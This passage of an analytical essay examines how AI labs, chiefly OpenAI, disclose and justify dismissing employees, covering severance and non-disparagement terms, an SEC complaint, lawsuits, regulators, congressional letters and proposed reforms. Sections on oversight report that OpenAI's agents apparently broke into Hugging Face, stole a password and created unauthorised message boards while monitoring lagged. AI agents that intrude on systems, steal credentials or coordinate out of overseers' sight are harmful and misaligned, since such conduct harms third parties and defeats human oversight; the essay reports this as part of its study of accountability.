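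Labs are unlikely to admit that they withhold details to protect their reputations, so the evidence for this motive is indirect. OpenAI has given the most detail in cases where it was the alleged victim, such as those involving the recording device and the files sent to personal accounts. It has given much less about the three researchers, whose dismissal raised questions about its own conduct. Concern for its reputation could explain this difference. A more innocent explanation is that the first two cases involved the police or the courts. There are too few cases to tell which is right.

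### What each reason can justify

The table applies the reasons to four facts that a lab might publish.

| Reason | Name | Rule broken | Type of conduct | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Withhold | Publish | Publish, unless it identifies someone | Publish |
| Defamation | Withhold | Publish without the name | Publish without the name | Publish |
| Court case or police inquiry | Withhold for a time | Withhold for a time | Withhold for a time | Usually publish |
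| Witnesses | Sometimes withhold | Publish | Withhold if it exposes a witness | Publish |
| Detection methods | No bearing | Publish | Publish, but not the method | Publish |
| Leaked information | No bearing | Publish | Publish the category, not the content | Publish |
| Reputation | No good reason to withhold | No good reason to withhold | No good reason to withhold | No good reason to withhold |

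It is fairly easy to justify withholding the names of dismissed employees, but very hard to justify withholding the number of cases. Meta showed that a lab can disclose this number when it told The Verge in February 2025 that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. That was roughly one in 3,700 of the about 74,000 people Meta employed at the time, and the figure identified nobody.

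Meta's number was still of limited use because the company did not disclose what the employees had leaked or how many others had received only a warning. Its spokesman said that leaking broke the rules "no matter the intent", so the 20 could have included someone trying to expose wrongdoing. A breakdown by rule and penalty would have been more informative. A smaller lab that dismisses one or two people a year could report several years together so that nobody could match the figure to a recent departure.

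### What OpenAI could have published about the bets

OpenAI disclosed the rule and the general type of conduct in the prediction-market case. It could have added several facts without pointing to anyone:

- when its explicit ban on such bets took effect, and whether the employee traded before or after that date
- whether the employee bet on one event or several
- whether it had reported the matter to a regulator
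- how many other employees it had investigated, and what penalties they received

The size of the bets is harder to disclose without identifying the employee. Polymarket's trades are public, so anyone could use an exact sum, contract and date to find the wallet, and possibly its owner. Even approximate details can identify a wallet when combined. Suppose that half of the 60 wallets Unusual Whales flagged bet on product launches, which leaves 30. If a third of those staked more than $10,000, 10 remain, and if a quarter of those traded in a particular month, only two or three remain. These proportions are invented, and the employee may not have owned any of the 60, but three harmless-sounding facts could come close to identifying someone.

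OpenAI could have avoided this by checking its description against the public ledger. If fewer than, say, 20 wallets matched, it could have widened the range until enough did. A description such as "between $1,000 and $100,000, on product launches" would let readers judge whether dismissal was a reasonable penalty and would probably match many traders.

It would also have to leave out the employee's job, because a description of someone's work can identify them far more easily than the size of a bet. Kalshi didn't name the MrBeast editor in its announcement, but news reports did. Some colleagues will guess the name anyway from who has left, and a range of sums would hardly help them guess.

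### How silence binds the person dismissed

An employee fired for leaking is still bound by the confidentiality agreement, which can make it impossible to answer the accusation fully. Balesni says he removed the sensitive details from what he shared. The obvious way to prove this is to publish the materials, but that could break the agreement if OpenAI still considers them confidential.

Severance agreements can also restrict what former employees say. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or if they later broke it. A U.S. Senate letter to Sam Altman in August 2024 described this as forcing employees to choose between their financial future and speaking out about safety. The New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, refused to sign and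 expected to give up equity worth about $1.7 million.

OpenAI could also put pressure on staff less openly, through its control over share sales. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could normally sell them only in tender offers, which the company organised. A former employee barred from these sales would keep the shares but normally couldn't turn them into cash. In July 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to OpenAI asking it to remove any terms that could shut critics out of tender offers.

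Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that Altman had already backed away from the threat to cancel equity before *A Right to Warn* appeared in June. About half of the current and former employees who signed that letter still did so anonymously. Those still working at the labs had other reasons to be careful, so their anonymity doesn't show that the exit terms alone were frightening people.

### The complaint to the SEC

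In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained about the company's agreements to the SEC, the stock-market regulator. They relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can be enough to break the rule. As the August Senate letter sets out, the whistleblowers alleged four faults:

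- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

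The complaint was legally plausible if the agreements contained those terms. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that threatened discipline if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of nobody the statement had silenced. The SEC has also applied the rule to private companies, such as Monolith Resources, which paid $225,000 in 2023 over separation agreements that made staff waive whistleblower awards.

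The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. A finding against the company would have been of limited help to employees, because the rule protects communication with the SEC but not with journalists or evaluators.

OpenAI told senators on 31 July 2024 that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, had informed them in May, and had updated the relevant documents in July. The whistleblowers had described a consent requirement, but OpenAI's current policy lets staff report to any outside authority without notifying the company first. OpenAI still uses non-disparagement clauses when both sides agree to them, and the ordinary duty of confidentiality remains.

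People who sign such agreements are much less likely to give their side, so the public hears disproportionately from those who refuse. Leopold Aschenbrenner turned down his equity and then described his dismissal on a podcast. OpenAI had not responded more than a week later, as thezvi noted, so for a time Aschenbrenner's was the only detailed account. Someone who took the money might have given an account more or less favourable to the company.

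### Exit terms at other labs

Anthropic had the same problem on a smaller scale. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some past severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and that some of these were unclear about whether signers could mention them. He said the company was removing such terms and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Consistent with this, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had no clauses that could deter people from raising such concerns.

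Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause against a former employee. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy director whom the company dismissed in 2017, had agreed to the clause in her severance agreement. When she published a memoir criticizing the company in March 2025, Meta went to an arbitrator, who ordered her to stop promoting it. Her work was not on AI, but the case shows that a severance agreement can restrict someone nearly eight years after a dismissal.

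Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have published their standard exit agreements. In California, a separation agreement cannot legally bar a former employee from discussing unlawful acts at work, such as harassment or discrimination, but it can bar them from discussing a lawful decision they consider dangerous.

### How facts came out anyway

Information about these cases has reached the public by several routes, which differ in how much they reveal and in who can check it.

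| Route | Example | What the public learned | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press leak | The prediction-market dismissal | The accusation and the rule | Reporters depend on what sources give them |
| Employee's own statement | The three researchers | The reasons they say OpenAI gave | One side's account, limited by confidentiality |
| Lawsuit | xAI's suit against a former engineer | A name and detailed allegations | The company chooses whether to sue |
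| Criminal charge | The recording device at OpenAI | A name, dates and physical evidence | Few breaches of conduct rules are crimes |
| Company figure | Meta's dismissals of leakers | A number | Nothing about individual cases |

A press leak can reveal a dismissal that the company would have kept quiet, but it can also hurt the employee. The three researchers wrote in their letter that they would have preferred to avoid publicity.

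A lawsuit usually reveals far more detail, because the company has to set out what it thinks happened and the defendant can reply. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had resigned, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI and had sold about $7 million of xAI shares. But a company sues to get something, such as the return of its files or an order against a rival. It has no such reason to sue an employee whose bets cost it nothing, or one whose dismissal it would struggle to defend. Dismissed employees can also sue, if they can afford to.

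A criminal prosecution has produced the most detail about a dismissed OpenAI employee, even before a trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives Alfozan's name, age and nationality and includes a photograph of the device. It also quotes the FBI's director on the alleged aim of capturing sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

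On 24 November a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer's motion said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete. Even if a jury acquits him, people who search for his name will still find reports of his arrest first.

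A trial at least tests the allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four charges of trade-secret theft against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of taking AI technology while secretly working for two companies in China. Prosecutors later added economic espionage charges, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 after hearing both sides.

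## What outsiders can check and who can compel answers

To verify a disciplinary case, someone outside the lab has to check four separate claims:

- The employee did what the lab accuses them of.
- A rule in force at the time forbade it.
- The investigation was fair.
- The lab treats similar cases alike.

Proof that an employee broke a rule doesn't establish that the lab enforced it fairly. A log might prove that an engineer sent a file to a friend, and the handbook might plainly forbid it, but the lab could still have refused to hear the engineer's explanation or not punished a manager who did the same thing.

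### What a press statement can support

A company's statement is good evidence that it dismissed someone, since companies have little reason to invent dismissals. The statement can also help show that a rule existed if it gives the rule's wording and date. OpenAI came fairly close in the prediction-market case, describing its ban but giving no starting date. In the case of the three researchers, it referred only to "clear policies", so readers can't compare the alleged conduct with a specific rule.

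A company's statement about an employee's conduct is only an accusation unless the employee agrees with it. The best-supported fact about the three researchers' conduct is that Jasmine Wang opened a sensitive email from an executive's inbox, because she says she did. OpenAI described a "thorough investigation" to CBS News, but that is the company's opinion of its own work. OpenAI hasn't said publicly how it treated other staff who did similar things.

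Companies also sometimes get the facts wrong. In their 2024 letter to Sam Altman, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan recalled that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed its denial after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. A statement deserves more trust when it hurts the company making it. For example, outsiders could reasonably believe OpenAI if it announced that it had only warned five other people for talking to METR on Signal.

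### What each outside party can see and force

| Outside party | What it can see | What it can force | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Leaks, interviews and public court files | Nothing | Sources choose what to show them |
| Third-party evaluators | The models, logs and staff that a lab makes available | Nothing | The lab sets the scope |
| Courts, through discovery | Personnel files, messages and access logs | Documents and sworn testimony | Somebody has to sue |
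| Labour regulators | Evidence about a complaint | Documents and testimony | Most cases depend on an employee's complaint |
| Market regulators | Trading records and the names behind accounts | Documents and testimony | They investigate the trades, not the dismissal |
| State attorneys general | Whatever is relevant to a possible breach of state law | Documents and written answers | They may keep what they learn secret |
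| Congress | Whatever a company volunteers or a committee demands | Documents and testimony, by committee subpoena | The majority party controls the committees |

Journalists have produced most of what the public knows about OpenAI's dismissals, but they can't compel anyone to hand over documents that would settle disagreements between sources. For example, Nolan relays a Bloomberg report that some of the information in the researchers' case concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Later reports said it concerned the designs of its models. Infrastructure details might help a hacker, while model designs might help a rival lab. Both accounts could be right, or a source could have used the words loosely.

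Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other, is the only route in the table that could readily test all four claims. If Tomek Korbak sued for retaliation, his lawyers could ask for his messages to METR, the policies in force when he sent them, the investigator's notes, and records of how OpenAI treated his colleagues. They could also question his managers under oath. OpenAI would probably ask the judge to keep the most sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement could end the case before trial. If an employment contract requires arbitration, the dispute may never reach a public court.

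Complaining to a labour regulator costs the employee less. California's Labor Commissioner accepts most retaliation complaints for a year after the event, and the National Labor Relations Board accepts charges for six months. An employee dismissed on 1 October 2026 would therefore have until around 1 October 2027 to file with the Commissioner and around 1 April 2027 to file with the Board. The Board protects only employees who act together over their working conditions, and it excludes supervisors, so a researcher who talks to an evaluator about a dangerous model may not qualify.

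In the prediction-market case, the CFTC could demand that a trading platform identify its customers, which outsiders analyzing wallets cannot do. That could prove who placed the bets without any help from OpenAI. But the agency would have no reason to ask whether dismissal was too harsh, and it normally keeps its investigations private unless it brings charges.

### The attorneys general and the FTC

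State attorneys general can demand documents before anyone has sued. In August, for example, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce documents under the state's deceptive trade practices law, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most of its sixteen requests concern that break-in and similar incidents, but one requires OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and another requires all documents relating to those concerns.

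None of the requests mentions discipline. But the subpoena defines "relating to" very broadly and covers documents OpenAI obtains later, so a dismissal file could still fall within the requests if it mentioned a complaint the employee had made about model testing. OpenAI could withhold documents covered by attorney-client privilege, but would have to list each one with its author, date and subject. Alabama might therefore learn that lawyers had written a report on an employee without being able to read it.

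A drawback of the demand for names is that it makes a company list its internal critics, some of whom may have spoken up on the understanding that few people would know. An attorney general who wanted to protect those employees could ask for the concerns first and the names only where necessary.

California's investigation and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry appear to cover security and safety practices, not the dismissals. Attorney General Rob Bonta was investigating the Hugging Face breach by 6 September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. OpenAI dismissed the researchers more than three weeks later. Reuters reported the subpoena on 1 October, the day the dismissals became public, and Nolan describes it as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks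 from OpenAI's models. News of the FTC inquiry, which concerns safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, came out on 30 September.

Either investigation could still cover the dismissals. Bonta's office could ask whether OpenAI had punished someone for revealing a security failure, and it also enforces SB 53. The FTC has less reason to ask, because it usually looks at whether a company has treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. It might take an interest if OpenAI had publicly promised to protect people who raise concerns and then broken that promise.

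Officials may also keep the answers they compel private. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026, after news of a separate multistate subpoena to OpenAI over possible harm to users, the Associated Press emailed a dozen state attorneys general for details and received no responses. SB 53 will eventually lead to yearly aggregated reports on disclosures made to California's attorney general, but these reports will not cover individual dismissals.

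### The letter from 20 House Democrats

On 29 October 2026, Congressman Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a fireable offence. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Other questions were about the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's pause on its most capable models.

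Full answers would have helped outsiders check the first two claims, that the conduct happened and that a rule forbade it. The members' question about other dismissals bears on equal treatment. No reply from OpenAI had become public by early December.

OpenAI doesn't have to reply to Casar's letter. Any member of Congress can write a letter, but only the House and its committees, which the majority party controls, can issue a subpoena. The letter's signatories were in the minority, and the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which Casar chairs, is not a committee. If OpenAI ignored a committee's subpoena, the House could vote to hold it in contempt and refer the matter for prosecution, whereas ignoring Casar risks only bad publicity. A false answer to him would probably also carry less legal risk than one to a committee, since the federal law on false statements to Congress covers investigations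 under a committee's authority, not ordinary correspondence with members.

A letter from a committee chair carries more weight because the chair can follow it with a subpoena. Comer (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Altman in May 2026 for documents and a briefing on conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers. His letter was also only a request, but he cited the committee's authority to investigate "any matter" at "any time". If Democrats won the majority, their chairs would have the same subpoena power.

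Casar had already seen the limits of voluntary replies. On 10 August he led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security incidents. His office sent three letters that day, and the two to the companies contained 23 numbered questions, with answers due on 24 August, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. In the third, the members asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, for public hearings with the chief executives, which the Democrats couldn't arrange themselves.

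OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. In a September press release, Casar called the response insufficient because the company had not released the logs he had asked for (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). According to his follow-up letter, OpenAI had pointed him to its blog post, a conference presentation and the outside assessment by METR and Redwood. The October letter added a more serious complaint, citing a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned those warnings.

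A letter can still be worth sending. For example, OpenAI's 2024 reply to senators about its non-disparagement clauses gave former employees a written statement to rely on. Companies seem most likely to answer a letter when they have already fixed the problem.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Access to a lab's models and logs is valuable, but it reveals very little about how the lab treats its staff, as the investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators read, mostly with the help of AI agents, about 1,300 transcripts of what OpenAI's agents had done and thought. They also had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, and spoke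 with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

This was unusually generous access for an outside group, but OpenAI set the dates in scope and supplied the data. It could also redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The work did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or its plans for fixing the problem.

The transcripts can show that an agent stole a password, but not that an employee had predicted it or that a manager had told the employee to stop complaining. They also would not include the reported warnings to executives. Conversations with staff were more useful for this. Several researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, two months before the attack. An inquiry with a wider scope could have asked who knew and what they did about it.

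The investigation is relevant to the dismissals because one of the three investigators, working under contract to METR, was Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher to whom OpenAI suspected staff of giving model designs. OpenAI had therefore let him read the unredacted reasoning of an unreleased model. It later removed from the published report some context about how that model was trained, which suggests that the investigators had learned it. So if OpenAI found that Greenblatt knew something confidential about its models, it would first have to rule out that he had learned it on its premises, with its consent. That possibility makes his knowledge much weaker evidence of a leak, though it wouldn't excuse an employee who sent him an unrelated design over Signal.

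METR could also help test the accusation against Korbak, because it received whatever he sent and its staff could compare that with what they had asked for. But they may need OpenAI's agreement to publish the result, and they would be witnesses in the dispute rather than neutral judges.

Evaluators also depend on labs inviting them back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing that their work might discourage labs from admitting outsiders in future, and say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The same pressure would be far stronger if a lab asked an evaluator to judge whether it had wrongly dismissed someone.

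### The WilmerHale review

An outside law firm can examine a personnel decision directly. OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and reinstated him within five days. In December a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review these events. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and examined more than 30,000 documents.

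On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm concluded that Altman's removal resulted from a breakdown of trust between him and the earlier board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

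Of the four claims, the summary is most useful for checking fairness, because it identifies specific faults in the process. It is little help in checking the conduct, because readers learned that the directors had stopped trusting Altman but not what he had told them or whether it was true. OpenAI never published a full report, and The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that WilmerHale had not written one and had briefed Taylor and Summers orally. If that is right, even later directors would have no complete record.

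On a podcast two months after the summary, Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, gave more detail about his conduct. She said that in October 2023 she had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She added that the board was already seriously discussing firing him by then (Fortune, 2024).

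More came out under oath in Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's change from a non-profit. In an October 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had also voted to remove Altman, described a 52-page memo he had prepared for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever said most of the supporting screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He also called the board's process rushed.

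His testimony supports WilmerHale's criticism of the process, but it also shows that the directors had far more written evidence than the summary suggests. Murati's testimony is harder to reconcile with the summary, because she said that Altman had not told her the truth about whether a new model needed to go through OpenAI's internal safety review. The summary could still be strictly accurate, since directors may dismiss a chief executive for being untruthful about safety without thinking that any product is unsafe. But a reader told only that the removal was not about safety would probably not have guessed that safety reviews were involved.

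OpenAI could commission a similar review of the three researchers' dismissal and publish an equally short summary. On this evidence, the summary might show whether the researchers had a fair chance to reply, but probably not what they did. It would help if the reviewers had to answer each of the four claims in writing and approve the published version. It would also help to include a statement like the one that opens METR's report, that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. The WilmerHale summary gave readers no such assurance.

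### Yearly counts and case summaries

A lab can disclose how it punishes misconduct without publishing anyone's personnel file. The easiest way is a yearly table of breaches and penalties. Siemens, the German engineering company, has for years reported how many compliance cases it received and how many ended in warnings or dismissals. The United Nations gives more detail, in a yearly report from the Secretary-General that describes the misconduct and penalty in each disciplinary case in a few lines, without names.

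Google already collects such figures. In 2021 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, obtained an internal document showing that the company had dismissed 36 people over security matters in 2020, up from 26 in 2019 and 18 in 2018. About 86% of the security allegations in 2020 involved mishandling confidential information. A lab that keeps such records would need perhaps a few days of staff time to publish them.

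Counts of breaches and penalties mainly help outsiders judge whether a lab treats employees equally, and they give only a rough indication. If a lab reported 40 breaches of its rule on messaging apps, with 37 warnings and three dismissals, people would rightly ask what was different about the three. A low total is harder to interpret, since staff could be behaving well or nobody could be checking. UN-style case summaries are more informative, but at a lab with a few thousand employees, colleagues and reporters would recognise many of the cases.

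### A reviewer with access to the files

An independent reviewer could read the evidence that a lab can't publish. The World Bank has a permanent reviewer of this kind, its Administrative Tribunal. The tribunal's judges hear complaints from staff and publish their decisions, sometimes without the employee's name. In disciplinary cases they ask whether the facts are established, whether they amount to misconduct, whether the penalty is proportionate and allowed by the Bank's rules, and whether the process was fair. Those questions cover nearly everything an outsider would want to know about the three researchers.

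The Bank has a tribunal partly because its legal immunity generally prevents staff from suing it in national courts. Labs have no such immunity and would have little need for a standing tribunal. A retired judge with a security clearance, or a lawyer chosen jointly by the lab and the employee, could decide disputed dismissals. If each case took 60 hours at $1,000 an hour, five cases a year would cost $300,000. These figures are invented, but the total is less than the roughly $400,000 in free computing credits that METR used to investigate a single incident.

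The main risk of a review for the lab is that one more person learns its secrets. That seems acceptable for a company that already shares them with outside lawyers, auditors and evaluators. The risk for the employee is that a reviewer paid by the lab may favour it, so both sides should have a say in choosing the reviewer. The review should happen only if the employee wants it, because some people would rather leave quietly.

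### Board approval for dismissing safety staff

Banks in the European Union can't remove their head of risk management without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role, because a good risk manager sometimes has to tell executives things they don't want to hear. The same reasoning applies to safety researchers at an AI lab, but the banking rule protects only one senior person, so a lab would have to decide how far down its ranks to extend the protection.

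Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, among other bodies. That committee could review any proposed dismissal of someone who assesses dangerous models or works with evaluators. A handful of cases a year would take little of the directors' time.

Directors would still see mostly what managers gave them, so the committee should hear from the employee directly. The public would see nothing unless the board announced its conclusion. A researcher who expects trouble might also ask for a transfer to safety work to gain the extra protection. Limiting the protection to people who had done such work for some months would prevent most of this.

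### Written reasons the employee may publish

If a dismissed worker asks within 15 working days, Minnesota requires the employer to give the truthful reason in writing within 10 working days of the request. The worker can't sue the employer for defamation over the statement. California has no equivalent general rule, but a lab could adopt the same practice and promise in the employment contract not to object if the employee publishes the statement.

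According to the account Forlini reports, Korbak never received such a letter. A useful letter would name the rule, describe the conduct and give approximate dates. If the details were secret, the lab could write one version for the employee and another for publication that gave only the type of information involved. The employee would decide whether to release the second version, so the lab couldn't use it to embarrass someone who wanted privacy.

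Lawyers would be tempted to make such letters as vague as possible, and OpenAI's public phrase about "accessing and handling sensitive company information" could easily become a standard paragraph. Even so, a vague letter would at least show that the company gave only a vague reason. Each letter would take a lawyer an hour or two and somewhat increase the company's risk in court if the stated reason turned out to be wrong.

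Written reasons and yearly counts are the obvious first steps, since both take little effort and neither requires a lab to open its files to anyone new. They would do little to show whether an investigation was fair, so a disputed dismissal of a safety researcher would still need an independent reviewer. All of these measures would be voluntary, and Koch and his co-authors see OpenAI's dismissals as a warning against relying on AI companies to police themselves. Labs would find it harder to drop a promise made in employment contracts than one made in a blog post, because a dismissed employee could ask a court to enforce it.
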